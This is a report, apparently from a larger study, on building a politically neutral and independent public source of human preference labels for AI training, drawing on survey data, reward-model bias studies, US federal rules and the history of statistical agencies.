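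The disadvantage is that people can agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Participants vote on a sentence, and then a model or a company decides how it applies to a particular answer. PRISM's survey, in which people described in their own words how an AI system should behave, gives evidence of how much this matters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 descriptions by the values they mentioned in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

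Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truth. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and others wanted facts they thought political correctness was suppressing. These can conflict. A vote on "The AI should tell the truth" would pass easily without resolving the dispute about vaccines or immigration.

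People openly disagreed on two subjects. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned limits on what AI will say, 65% favored them and 23% opposed them, often calling them censorship. Many people also gave conditions, such as avoiding rude language unless the user asks for it. A label on a single pair of answers can't express such a condition, although a reward model could learn it from enough varied examples.

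The study shows that people differ, but it probably exaggerates how much. Participants wrote about 40 words each, so they named what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. When PRISM asked the same people directly how important various qualities were, factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with little variation. Reflecting their own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely. The categories are also rough, since two people who independently sorted a tenth of the descriptions agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect).

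These results suggest that people broadly agree that AI should be accurate and useful, but disagree about its manner, its limits and whose facts to trust. Preference labels are also not always a reliable guide to accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 answers with factual claims in 50 of PRISM's conversations, and nine of the 12 had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the answer with the most errors. A public source could use a vote on principles to find out which subjects divide people, collect most of its labels on those subjects, and leave factual accuracy to experts.

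### What no dataset combines

Each of the six has a feature that a public source should copy. PRISM links every rating to a detailed profile, Community Alignment has many annotators per prompt and a wide choice of answers, HelpSteer3 publishes its instructions, and Arena keeps collecting new votes on current models. None of the six combines these features, and all of them lack two other important ones. None recruited people at random, and none has long-term collection run on equal terms for every developer by an institution that doesn't depend on AI companies' money. PRISM and Community Alignment come closest, but PRISM finished in a month and Community Alignment belongs to Meta.

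Volunteer projects have had particular trouble lasting. ShareGPT, a plugin for sharing ChatGPT conversations, collected over 400,000 of them and published 90,000 before its service shut down. A similar site, Collective Cognition, is also inactive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed the ShareLM plugin to avoid such problems. It records chats automatically, so people don't have to click a button each time, and gives them 24 hours to delete anything private. Ten test users rated the installation 4.8 out of 5 on average, but the researchers acknowledge that the plugin still had few users. Most of the 2.3 million conversations in the ShareLM collection come from older datasets, including WildChat, PRISM and Arena.

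Convenience therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The plugin worked only with certain websites for open models, and test users rated how often they used such models at just 2.7 out of 5. A project like this also depends on other companies' websites, which can change at any time. Contributors get little in return. Arena, the only volunteer effort here that has kept growing, gives people free use of leading models and now has revenue to pay for them. *Data Flywheels and Public AI* suggests starting with notably good, bad or interesting chats, because collecting them is fun even before the dataset is large enough to be useful. That might attract enthusiasts, but it would make the sample even less representative of the public.

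Old volunteer data stays in use. HelpSteer3, published in 2025, took its coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, whose users had written them before April 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the multilingual prompts are relatively easy because people expected less of models at the time. Paid projects also go out of date if nobody funds the next round. NVIDIA released three generations of HelpSteer in under two years because it needs the data for its own models. Whoever runs a public source would not have that reason to keep updating it.

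## Political neutrality: experiments, surveys and rules

PRISM and Community Alignment balanced some of their annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by politics. A public source that collects labels on abortion or immigration can't ignore its annotators' politics, because people who dislike a result will ask who produced it. "Neutral" can mean three things, and a source can be neutral in one sense but not the others.

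- Balanced sample: the annotators' political views match the population's.
- Even-handed material: the prompts, answers and instructions don't favor a side.
- Impartial institution: the organization takes no position on the issues and gains nothing from a particular result.

Pew Research Center is an impartial institution that takes no policy positions and names The Pew Charitable Trusts as its primary funder. But the volunteers in its 2024 test of opt-in respondents, described earlier, leaned to one side, and every screened sample wrongly put Kamala Harris ahead of Donald Trump.

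A politically balanced group of raters can't correct for slanted material. If both answers to "Why do Republicans want to stop people from voting?" accept the premise, the answer raters prefer will accept it too, whoever the raters are. "Why do Democrats want illegal votes counted?" has the same problem, with the opposite slant. Selective publication can also mislead, even when the sample and questions are sound. A party's own pollster may draw an excellent sample and write fair questions, because the campaign needs accurate results, but then publish only the results that help the party.

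Instructions can also be slanted. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that the codebooks developers write for ranking answers are full of value judgments. Annotators who must choose the "less harmful" answer about gun control first have to decide whether guns or gun laws do more harm, unless the codebook's writers have already decided for them by defining harm.

### Do annotators' politics change their labels?

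On some subjects, people's ratings vary with their political and social attitudes. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, while people more concerned about the harm of hate speech rated them as more offensive.

Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, directly tested how raters' party affects their labels. They collected 3,750 YouTube comments on cable news videos about LGBTQ+ issues. One Republican, one Democrat and one independent labeled each comment as positive, negative or neutral toward LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. They then trained a separate model on each group's labels and compared the three models on 150,000 new comments. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement.

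| Groups compared | Agreement between people | Agreement between models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The models agreed with each other more than the people did, probably because training averages out individual quirks. But the political difference remained. Democrats agreed with independents more than with Republicans, by 0.07 among the people and 0.10 among the models. The study can't show how often two Republicans agree with each other, because each comment had only one annotator from each group.

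Politics has had a smaller effect on ratings of AI answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 Americans and Germans rated a model's answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the same answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did, but politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Ali and colleagues then trained versions of seven models on equal amounts of either liberal or conservative feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the versions trained on liberal feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness and no differently on toxicity.

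Their results also support keeping disagreement in the data. Training on the average rating of each answer reduced toxicity by 0.229 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for the majority's rating. Keeping every rating reduced it most, by 0.242, though it also supplied about three times as many examples.

Neither study used preference labels on openly political questions, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. A public source should assume it could be large and include annotators from each side. If 30% of the panel is Republican, 17% of comparisons with five randomly chosen annotators will have no Republicans. For political comparisons, the source could follow Pofcher and colleagues by randomly choosing one annotator from each party and one independent, then filling the other two places from the whole panel. Weights would correct for the groups that this overrepresents.

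### Do reward models lean politically?

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data, using 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but on taxes the models scored the right-leaning statements higher.

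A second experiment makes it less certain that left-leaning annotators explain why reward models favor left-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues trained 12 reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using facts about science, everyday life and subjects covered by Wikipedia, after removing the small amount of political content. Eleven of the 12 still favored the left-leaning statements. Simple word patterns might explain the result for one of the four datasets, but not for the others. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements used in the test, made the left-leaning ones sound more like established facts.

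The lean could also come from the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical labels. The reward models scored one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The difference shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to close most of the difference, and even that wasn't enough for a third model, Qwen.

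Christian and colleagues didn't measure left-right political leaning, but their finding implies a limit on what a balanced panel can achieve. The example source has 100,000 comparisons, of which perhaps 20,000 are political. Developers who trained on the same labels could still end up with reward models that lean in different directions.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used a different test, comparing seven reward models with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 survey questions. The models matched people with more extreme political views relatively poorly and less-educated Southerners best, which one would not expect of left-leaning models. Two of the seven appear to be the same models that Fulay and colleagues tested, so the different measures probably account for much of the disagreement between the studies. Fulay and colleagues looked at which of two statements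 scored higher. Elle compared the spread of scores across all the possible answers, and on that measure a model with only weak preferences will resemble a group whose members are divided. If a public source reported a single "bias score", its choice of test would therefore be a political choice.

### What Americans see in the answers

Sean Westwood, who later built the survey-taking agent described above, worked with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall on a survey of how the public judges AI models' political answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked people to judge the answers in pairs. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

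*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second strongest, although the company advertises its lack of bias. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that xAI's Grok ranked as the most left-leaning in a later run on models released by late summer 2025. Developers have since replaced these models, so the survey's method is now more useful than its rankings.

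The researchers also told models to be neutral. An Alibaba model had argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while a Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides. People saw the neutral answers as less slanted and of higher quality, and perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

In the later run, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people had scored as unslanted. If that holds for preference labels, a balanced panel would push models toward neutrality even if it were asked only to pick the better answer. But people may fail to notice a slant they agree with, so some answers may have seemed neutral because people liked them. The experiment with neutral instructions is stronger evidence, because there the researchers themselves changed the answers.

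Perceived slant can also differ from bias. If most people believe something false, a correct answer will look slanted to them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions that depend on values. As an example of neutrality carried too far, Hall cites Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets had. Neutral answers can also favor the status quo by treating every proposal for change as one side of a balanced debate.

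Anthropic and OpenAI have used AI models to grade their own models for political bias. Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and reports that AI graders often disagree with ordinary Americans about which answers are slanted. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes AI models, and to a16z crypto, on matters unrelated to this research.) Harrison notes that large surveys of this kind are too expensive to run regularly. A data source with a standing panel could collect ratings of political slant during its normal labeling work. After an annotator labels a political comparison, the source could ask whether either answer favored a party. It should ask only a random half of the panel, in case the question makes people judge later comparisons differently.

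### Choosing the political prompts

Survey organizations have several ways to keep their questions even-handed, and a public source could adapt most of them. None has much of a track record with AI training data.

The simplest rule is balanced wording, such as "Do you favor or oppose this law?" instead of "Do you favor this law?" Small changes in wording can greatly affect answers. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should "forbid" them. The source can apply this rule to its own instructions and to any prompts it writes. But real users often ask loaded questions, and rewriting them would hide how models respond. It is better to keep the loaded prompt and add its mirror image, like the two voting questions above, so that neither party's assumptions dominate the dataset.

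Topics need to be chosen with the same care. The reward models favored the left on climate and the right on taxes, so a test with ten prompts on climate and one on taxes would make them look further left overall. Westwood's team asked respondents what else they would ask the models and added some of their suggestions. The example source could ask its panel the same question and draw equal numbers of topics at random from the suggestions of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

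Pollsters use split-sample tests to find out whether wording matters, and the example source would do the same by giving each half of its panel a different version of its main question. A test on a single prompt needs about 1,600 labels per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Testing ten prompts would use 32,000 labels, about a third of the 100,000 political labels assumed earlier. The source could run this test on its most disputed prompts but not on all 20,000 political comparisons.

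For the rest, the source could have reviewers with opposing views read a random sample of prompts and answers. Reviewers from each side would check whether at least one answer makes their side's case as they would make it themselves, and write one if none does. They shouldn't be able to delete topics, because each party could then remove subjects that embarrass it. Publishing the reviewers' objections would let outsiders judge whether the source had dealt with them fairly.

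Weighting on past vote keeps the panel's political balance close to the last election result, but it relies on members reporting their vote correctly. Suppose two candidates split the vote almost evenly and the panel matches that result, but 4% of the loser's voters now say they backed the winner. The panel's reported vote would be 52 to 48. Weighting it back to 50–50 would give the loser's real voters almost 52% of the weight. If 70% of them prefer answer A, compared with 30% of the winner's voters, the error in measured support for A is less than 1 point. The source could reduce this error further by recording each member's vote soon after the election and reusing that record.

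A bigger problem is that the Republicans and Democrats who agree to label AI answers may not think like others in their party. Weighting by past vote also misses the roughly one-third of eligible Americans who didn't vote in 2024, so they need a weighting group of their own.

### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

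The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11, sets out how agencies must apply the order. New contracts for language models must include the two principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also ask for bias test results, but should avoid demanding sensitive details such as the model's weights. They can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though the office encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

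The rules apply to federal purchases, not to what companies sell to the public. The Department of Energy (2026) passed them on to its purchasing staff in May. The rules expire on December 11, 2027, unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

Neither the order nor the guidance defines how to measure neutrality or how much slant is too much. A vendor can submit its own test by its own method, which is the self-grading that Hall objects to. The ban also covers only intentional bias, so a developer has arguably broken no rule if its reward model leans left after training only on scientific facts, as some did in the experiments above. The two principles may conflict if training for truthfulness produces a political lean.

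The order's title echoes one side's complaint, and a later president could define bias differently. A public source that adjusted its labels to fit the current definition would not be institutionally neutral, even if its panel were balanced. It could instead publish its measurements and let agencies, vendors and critics use them.

### Scoring models against a public panel

Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, propose a standard that the federal rules lack. Agencies would prefer models that reason about hard cases as the public does, a property they call public reasoning fidelity. It would work as follows:

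1. A committee for one field, such as policing or the courts, writes realistic cases and keeps them sealed until the test, so that developers can't train on them.
2. A panel drawn by lot reads the facts and the competing arguments, reaches a decision and explains it.
3. The AI models receive the same material.
4. The committee scores each model on how closely its decisions and its reasons match the panel's.

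A new federal commission would run the process, with legal protection from political interference modeled on that of the US Sentencing Commission.

To support the idea, Frazier and Reddie cite a *Washington Post* test of leading models in which only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave neutral answers at least half the time. That test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. Frazier and Reddie propose comparing a model's full decisions and reasons with a panel's, which is closer to how governments would use the models.

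The proposal has not been tried, and parts of it are less neutral than they seem. People can decline to serve, so although Frazier and Reddie argue that nobody can pack a lottery, at response rates like those of Pew's panel it would mostly decide who gets an invitation. They also want the panel for immigration cases to mirror the communities that appear before immigration courts, but many voters would want it to represent the whole country, and the two panels might well disagree. An appointed committee would also have to judge how a model's reasons compare with a panel's. A public source could help by supplying the panel and publishing the cases after each test, leaving the choice of model to others.

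### When the majority is wrong, or overrides everyone else

Frazier and Reddie concede that their score rewards a model for matching public opinion, not for the quality of its answers. If the public is mistaken, a model that shares the mistake scores higher than one that reasons better. Developers would then have a reason to train models to echo public opinion.

They reply in part that panelists would study the evidence first, as members of citizens' assemblies do. That should reduce errors, though on a technical subject such as bank regulation, the panel may follow whichever expert presents the case best. They also say that the score should inform officials, who could decide that the law or technical facts justify differing from the public. This limit is sensible, but it fits poorly with their suggestion that the closest match should get "a significant preference" in purchasing. Checking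 factual accuracy separately and using the panel only for questions of value would be safer.

On questions of value, the danger is that a majority overrides everyone else, and there may be no clear majority. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three answers.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
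|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so a majority prefers some other answer to each of the three. The winner depends on the counting rule:

- A wins if the answer with the fewest first choices, C, drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice.
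- B wins if the narrowest of the three victories, A's over B, doesn't count.
- C wins if each answer gets two points for a first choice and one for a second.

A standard reward model trained on equal numbers of labels for each pair ranks options by their total number of wins, so it would also put C first, and the developer would have chosen a voting rule without noticing.

A data source that publishes how opinion divides doesn't have to declare a winner. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) measures how far a model's distribution of answers is from a population's. If the public splits 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority's answer is 40 points off, while one that gives each answer in proportion matches exactly. However, someone who asks the second model once still hears only one side. Conitzer and colleagues suggest picking a few answers that together represent the voters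 and listing them in a single reply. Similarly, for abortion, guns and immigration, Frazier and Reddie would stop scoring models against the average view and instead test whether the models present each side fairly.

This approach is wrong for questions of fact. If 30% of people believe a false claim about vaccines, a model shouldn't repeat it 30% of the time. The approach also can't settle cases in which an agency has to act. An agency must grant or deny an asylum claim, and an applicant needs the law's protection even if most of the public would turn them away.

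## Independence: the record of statistical agencies and data suppliers

Even a panel that matches the public's politics can produce suspect data if a minister can hold back its results or a large customer can choose its questions. Government statistical agencies have faced the threat of interference by ministers for decades, because figures on jobs and prices can lose a government votes. The history of the companies that sell labels to AI developers is the best guide to the threat from large customers.

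### What the rules promise

The broadest rules are the UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014 and which no court or inspector enforces. Under these principles, countries should let statistical agencies choose their methods on professional grounds, give everyone equal access to the results and keep individual answers confidential. Agencies may also correct people who misuse their figures.

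American agencies also have a guide from the National Academies, which advise the federal government on science. *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) asks agencies to be relevant, credible, trusted, independent and innovative. It is only advice, but it lists the laws, regulations and other documents that support each aim. A 2024 regulation, 5 CFR Part 1321, usually called the Trust Regulation, is the only one listed that supports all five.

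The Office of Management and Budget's regulation, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), took effect on December 10, 2024. It covers 16 statistical agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau, and the "parent" departments that house them. Congress had already given these agencies four responsibilities, and the regulation turns them into specific duties.

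| Responsibility | What the agency controls | Limits on the parent department |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and timely information | What to publish, what it contains and when; it announces regular release dates before each year begins | It must give notice of anything that could affect the timing |
| Credible and accurate work | Methods and quality standards | Its staff may not comment publicly on data before the release, unless the agency's head has chosen them to |
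| Objective work | Staffing priorities and how to present results | It may not require approval of a publication's content |
| Confidentiality | Who sees individual answers | Its staff may not see them without the agency's permission |

The regulation would not apply to a new nonprofit, but a public source could copy most of these terms into its charter. Under one of the most useful terms, an agency that gives one user a publishable product must offer it free to everybody. A similar rule at Arena would have prevented the unequal sharing of votes described earlier.

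The regulation is still in force but largely untested. Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, said in November 2025 that nobody had tried to withdraw or change it (Wogan, *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*, 2025). Each parent department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must check compliance at least every three years, but these routine reviews can't start before December 10, 2026. They will also cover whether the agency has enough resources (Congressional Research Service, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation*, 2025). A council of agency heads and other statistical officials can ask for an earlier review, but the inspector general may refuse.

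The watchdogs are themselves vulnerable. President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and in 2025 his administration withheld money from the council that must write the guidance for these reviews (Newhouse, *Who watches the watchdogs?*, 2026). The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department is also 19% smaller than at the end of 2024 (Newhouse, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, 2026).

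The chief statistician, who works in the White House's Office of Management and Budget, is responsible for following up any problems found in a review. Bloomberg Law's *Stuart Levenbach, Trump's CFPB Choice, Is Now Chief Statistician* (2026) reports that the post went in January to an official of that office whom Trump had nominated to run a consumer finance agency. Potok asked what would happen if a department ignored the chief statistician, which the regulation does not adequately address. Its compliance section provides for action against a statistical agency that persistently breaks the rules, but names no penalty for the department above it.

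### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a weak jobs report that cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. That day, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the numbers "rigged" without giving evidence. He also accused her of faking job figures to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, citing an overstatement of 818,000 jobs. The bureau had found that error itself by comparing its survey with tax records, and had announced it in August 2024, more than two months before the vote.

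The commissioner's term of office was the protection that failed. The law sets the term at four years but lets the president end it early, and the Trust Regulation did not prevent that. The regulation's ban on early comment is also limited, because it applies to a department's staff but not to the president. In June 2018, Trump hinted at a good jobs report about an hour before its release.

Control over publication held up better. BLS's career staff kept publishing, and the next report was also bad for the administration, with only 22,000 new jobs in August and a revised loss of 13,000 in June. The Senate also provided some protection. The White House withdrew its first choice for commissioner, the conservative economist E.J. Antoni, amid doubts among Republican senators. On August 7, 2026, after the bureau had gone a year without a permanent head, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an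 inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The vote was 51 to 47, but it covered dozens of nominees at once, so the margin is a poor measure of support for Matsumoto.

Meanwhile, the bureau lost about a fifth of its staff, going from 2,321 employees in the 2024 fiscal year to 1,846 on July 1, 2026, when 12 of its 36 leadership posts were vacant (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, *2026 Midyear Update*, 2026). The cuts probably weren't a punishment for the jobs report, because all 13 main statistical agencies lost staff, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* counts more than 264,000 positions cut across the federal government in 18 months. But whatever the reason for the cuts, an agency needs skilled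 people to keep its figures accurate. The administration has also proposed moving BLS into the Department of Commerce and cutting its budget by 5.7%.

Deep cuts at the National Center for Education Statistics show that a government can leave the country knowing less about its schools without falsifying any data. In March 2025, the government dismissed all but three of the center's roughly 100 employees. By July 2026 the center had 12 employees, and 25 of its 74 studies and other projects tracked by the American Statistical Association were inactive. Congress had given the center $315 million for 2025, but as of spring 2026 the Department of Education and the White House budget office had agreed to spend only $154 million of it.

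In June 2026, the Department of Commerce issued an order restricting the techniques that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may use to protect confidentiality. The Trust Regulation reserves that choice for the agencies, so Pierson and colleagues, including Potok, conclude that the order seems to undermine the regulation. They work with the American Statistical Association, which lobbies for these agencies, but the text of the regulation supports their reading.

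Public trust also fell. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that 57% of American adults tended to trust federal statistics in June 2025, 55% in August and 52% in September. The decline coincided with the dismissal, but three polls can't show whether the dismissal caused it. Some people may have believed Trump's accusation that earlier figures were rigged, and others may have doubted later figures because of the dismissal.

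### Putting a price on lost trust

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to estimate what the dismissal cost. Their study, first released in April 2026, uses an event-study design, which compares the period just before an event with the period just after it. They measured uncertainty with a daily index based on how many newspaper articles use terms related to uncertainty about economic policy. The calculation has five steps:

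1. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before August 1 and 378.0 in the week that began that day, a rise of 126.8 points.
2. Large revisions to job figures tend to raise the index anyway. Allowing for this, using jobs reports since 1985, leaves 118.4 points.
3. Of 253 news articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty", 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS. That is 18.6%, so Bloom and colleagues attribute 18.6% of the rise, or 22 points, to the dismissal.
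4. An earlier study linked a 90-point rise lasting a month to a 1.1% fall in industrial production. Scaled down to 22 points for one week and applied to the whole economy, this is a loss of about 0.06% of GDP, or $19.3 billion.
5. The bureau's annual budget was $704 million, so the loss was about $27 for every dollar of it. They report this as about $25.

The third step is fragile because an article that mentions BLS and uncertainty may be about the weak jobs report rather than the dismissal. Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, also announced her resignation on August 1, and the evening before, Trump had signed an order setting new tariffs on dozens of countries. As an upper bound, Bloom and colleagues divide the whole rise between McEntarfer and Kugler according to how often the news named each. This attributes 70% to the dismissal and raises the estimated loss to $73 billion, or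 about $104 per dollar, but it leaves out the tariffs.

The fourth step probably overstates the loss, because factories usually cut back more than the rest of the economy when times are uncertain. The same earlier study found that employment fell by only 0.35%. Using that figure for the whole economy would reduce the estimate to about $9 per dollar. But the calculation also assumes that the extra uncertainty lasted only a week. If it lasted a month, the loss would be more than four times as large. The study infers the lost output from the news index, and nobody observed it directly.

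Even if the estimate were exact, it wouldn't show that an extra dollar for BLS produces $25 of benefits. It compares the damage from one attack on the bureau's credibility with a year's budget, but firing the commissioner saved almost none of that budget. Groshen is a former BLS commissioner, and McEntarfer commented on a draft, so people close to the case were involved in the study. At most, it supports the claim that trust in a widely used source can be worth more than the source costs to run. It can't be used to value preference labels, since a public source of them would start with no markets or central bank relying on it.

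### Argentina: false figures and the people who checked them

In Argentina the government went further and corrupted the figures. In early 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, INDEC. By Bevacqua's account, officials had demanded the names of the shops where INDEC collected prices, which were confidential by law. For several years afterward, INDEC reported annual inflation of roughly 10%, while private economists estimated 20% or more. The low figures made the government's record look better and reduced what it owed on bonds linked to inflation.

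Argentina had a statistical secrecy law, and its statistics institute had a professional staff, but neither stopped the government from replacing the people in charge. The institute was part of the economy ministry, so the officials who benefited from lower inflation figures could choose who produced them.

The check that worked on Argentina's official inflation figures came from outside the government. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries between 2007 and 2011. His results roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina, inflation measured online was nearly three times the official rate. The government couldn't easily dismiss this result because the same method had worked in the other four countries.

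In 2011 the Argentine government fined private economists for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of congress, who had legal immunity, then began announcing an average of those estimates each month. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in February 2013, six years after Bevacqua's removal, and lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had replaced the index.

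The episode shows the value of letting many people measure the same thing, as long as the law protects them. It also shows that international pressure can be far too slow for AI training, because in six years developers would have released many generations of models trained on corrupted labels.

### Greece: accurate figures and a convicted statistician

In Greece, the official figures stood, but the person responsible for them was left unprotected. After a scandal over earlier governments' badly understated deficits, a 2010 law made the statistical agency, ELSTAT, independent of the finance ministry. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took charge that August. In November, ELSTAT raised its estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6% of GDP to 15.4%. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted the new figure.

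Critics accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify harsh spending cuts, and prosecutors pursued the case for years. Greek courts eventually cleared him of falsifying the figures. But in 2017, a court convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. Greece's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2018. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that the supreme court had treated him unfairly, because it gave no reasons for ignoring a request to refer questions to the EU's highest court.

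Eurostat kept accepting Georgiou's figures while he was on trial for them. European rules give the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for methods and releases, but they did not protect him in Greece, where a court relied on a national rule about the board and treated a professional decision as a crime.

The charter of a public source should therefore state the division of powers clearly. The board could approve the budget and the general research plan, but it should never vote on results. The source should also pay the legal costs of staff who are sued or prosecuted for publishing honest results, including after they leave. Otherwise, a future director who remembers that Georgiou spent more than a decade in court may find a reason to delay an unwelcome release.

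### Scale AI and its customers

For label suppliers, the pressure comes from investors. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest sellers of human feedback data, which supplied labels for HelpSteer3. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board. Meta's shares carried no votes, and Scale promised to stay independent and protect its customers' data.

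Rival customers weren't reassured. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had started winding that work down earlier. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff. It said that it had expanded too quickly and that demand had shifted, so the layoffs can't all be blamed on the Meta deal.

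Google and OpenAI responded to the risk that Meta could see their data or change labels, though there was no public evidence that it had done either. The prompts and instructions that a developer sends to a labeling company can reveal what the developer is trying to fix in its next model. A public source that accepts answers from unreleased models would hold similarly sensitive information, at least until publication. Developers would have little reason to trust its promise of independence if one of them owned part of it or employed its former director.

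The customers could protect themselves because other companies sold similar services, so Google could take its business elsewhere when it distrusted Scale. That protection is much weaker if a single public source becomes the standard. It also doesn't help citizens, who have no contract to cancel if a supplier misreports what they think. And a large customer that can leave can also threaten to do so over a result it dislikes.

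The source should therefore refuse investment from developers and get no more than perhaps a tenth of its income from any one of them. It should also ban senior staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. The ban would make recruitment harder and more expensive, since developers pay very well.

### Where could a public source live?

No legal form solves all of these problems. Chan and colleagues' 2023 plan for a data trust relied on a government-backed board, but several other kinds of institution could host a trust. The table gives the usual arrangement for each.

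| Home | Who appoints the head | Who can remove the head | Who pays | Most likely capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | The president, often with the Senate | Usually the president | Congress, each year | The party in power |
| Chartered nonprofit | Its board | Its board | Grants, donations or Congress | Whoever picks the board or pays most |
| University consortium | The member universities | The member universities | Research grants | Grant-makers, including government and AI companies |
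| International body | Member governments | Member governments | Member governments | Its largest members |
| Body funded by an industry levy | A board or regulator | A board or regulator | Compulsory fees on developers | Developers, through lobbying over the fee and the board |

A federal agency has the strongest legal powers and the best access to address lists and population figures. But after 2025, it's hard to recommend one for labels on political questions. Congress could allow the agency's head to be dismissed only for misconduct, but in 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down such protection at two agencies that each had a single director. A multi-member commission would depend less on trust in any one person, though the president might still choose most of its members.

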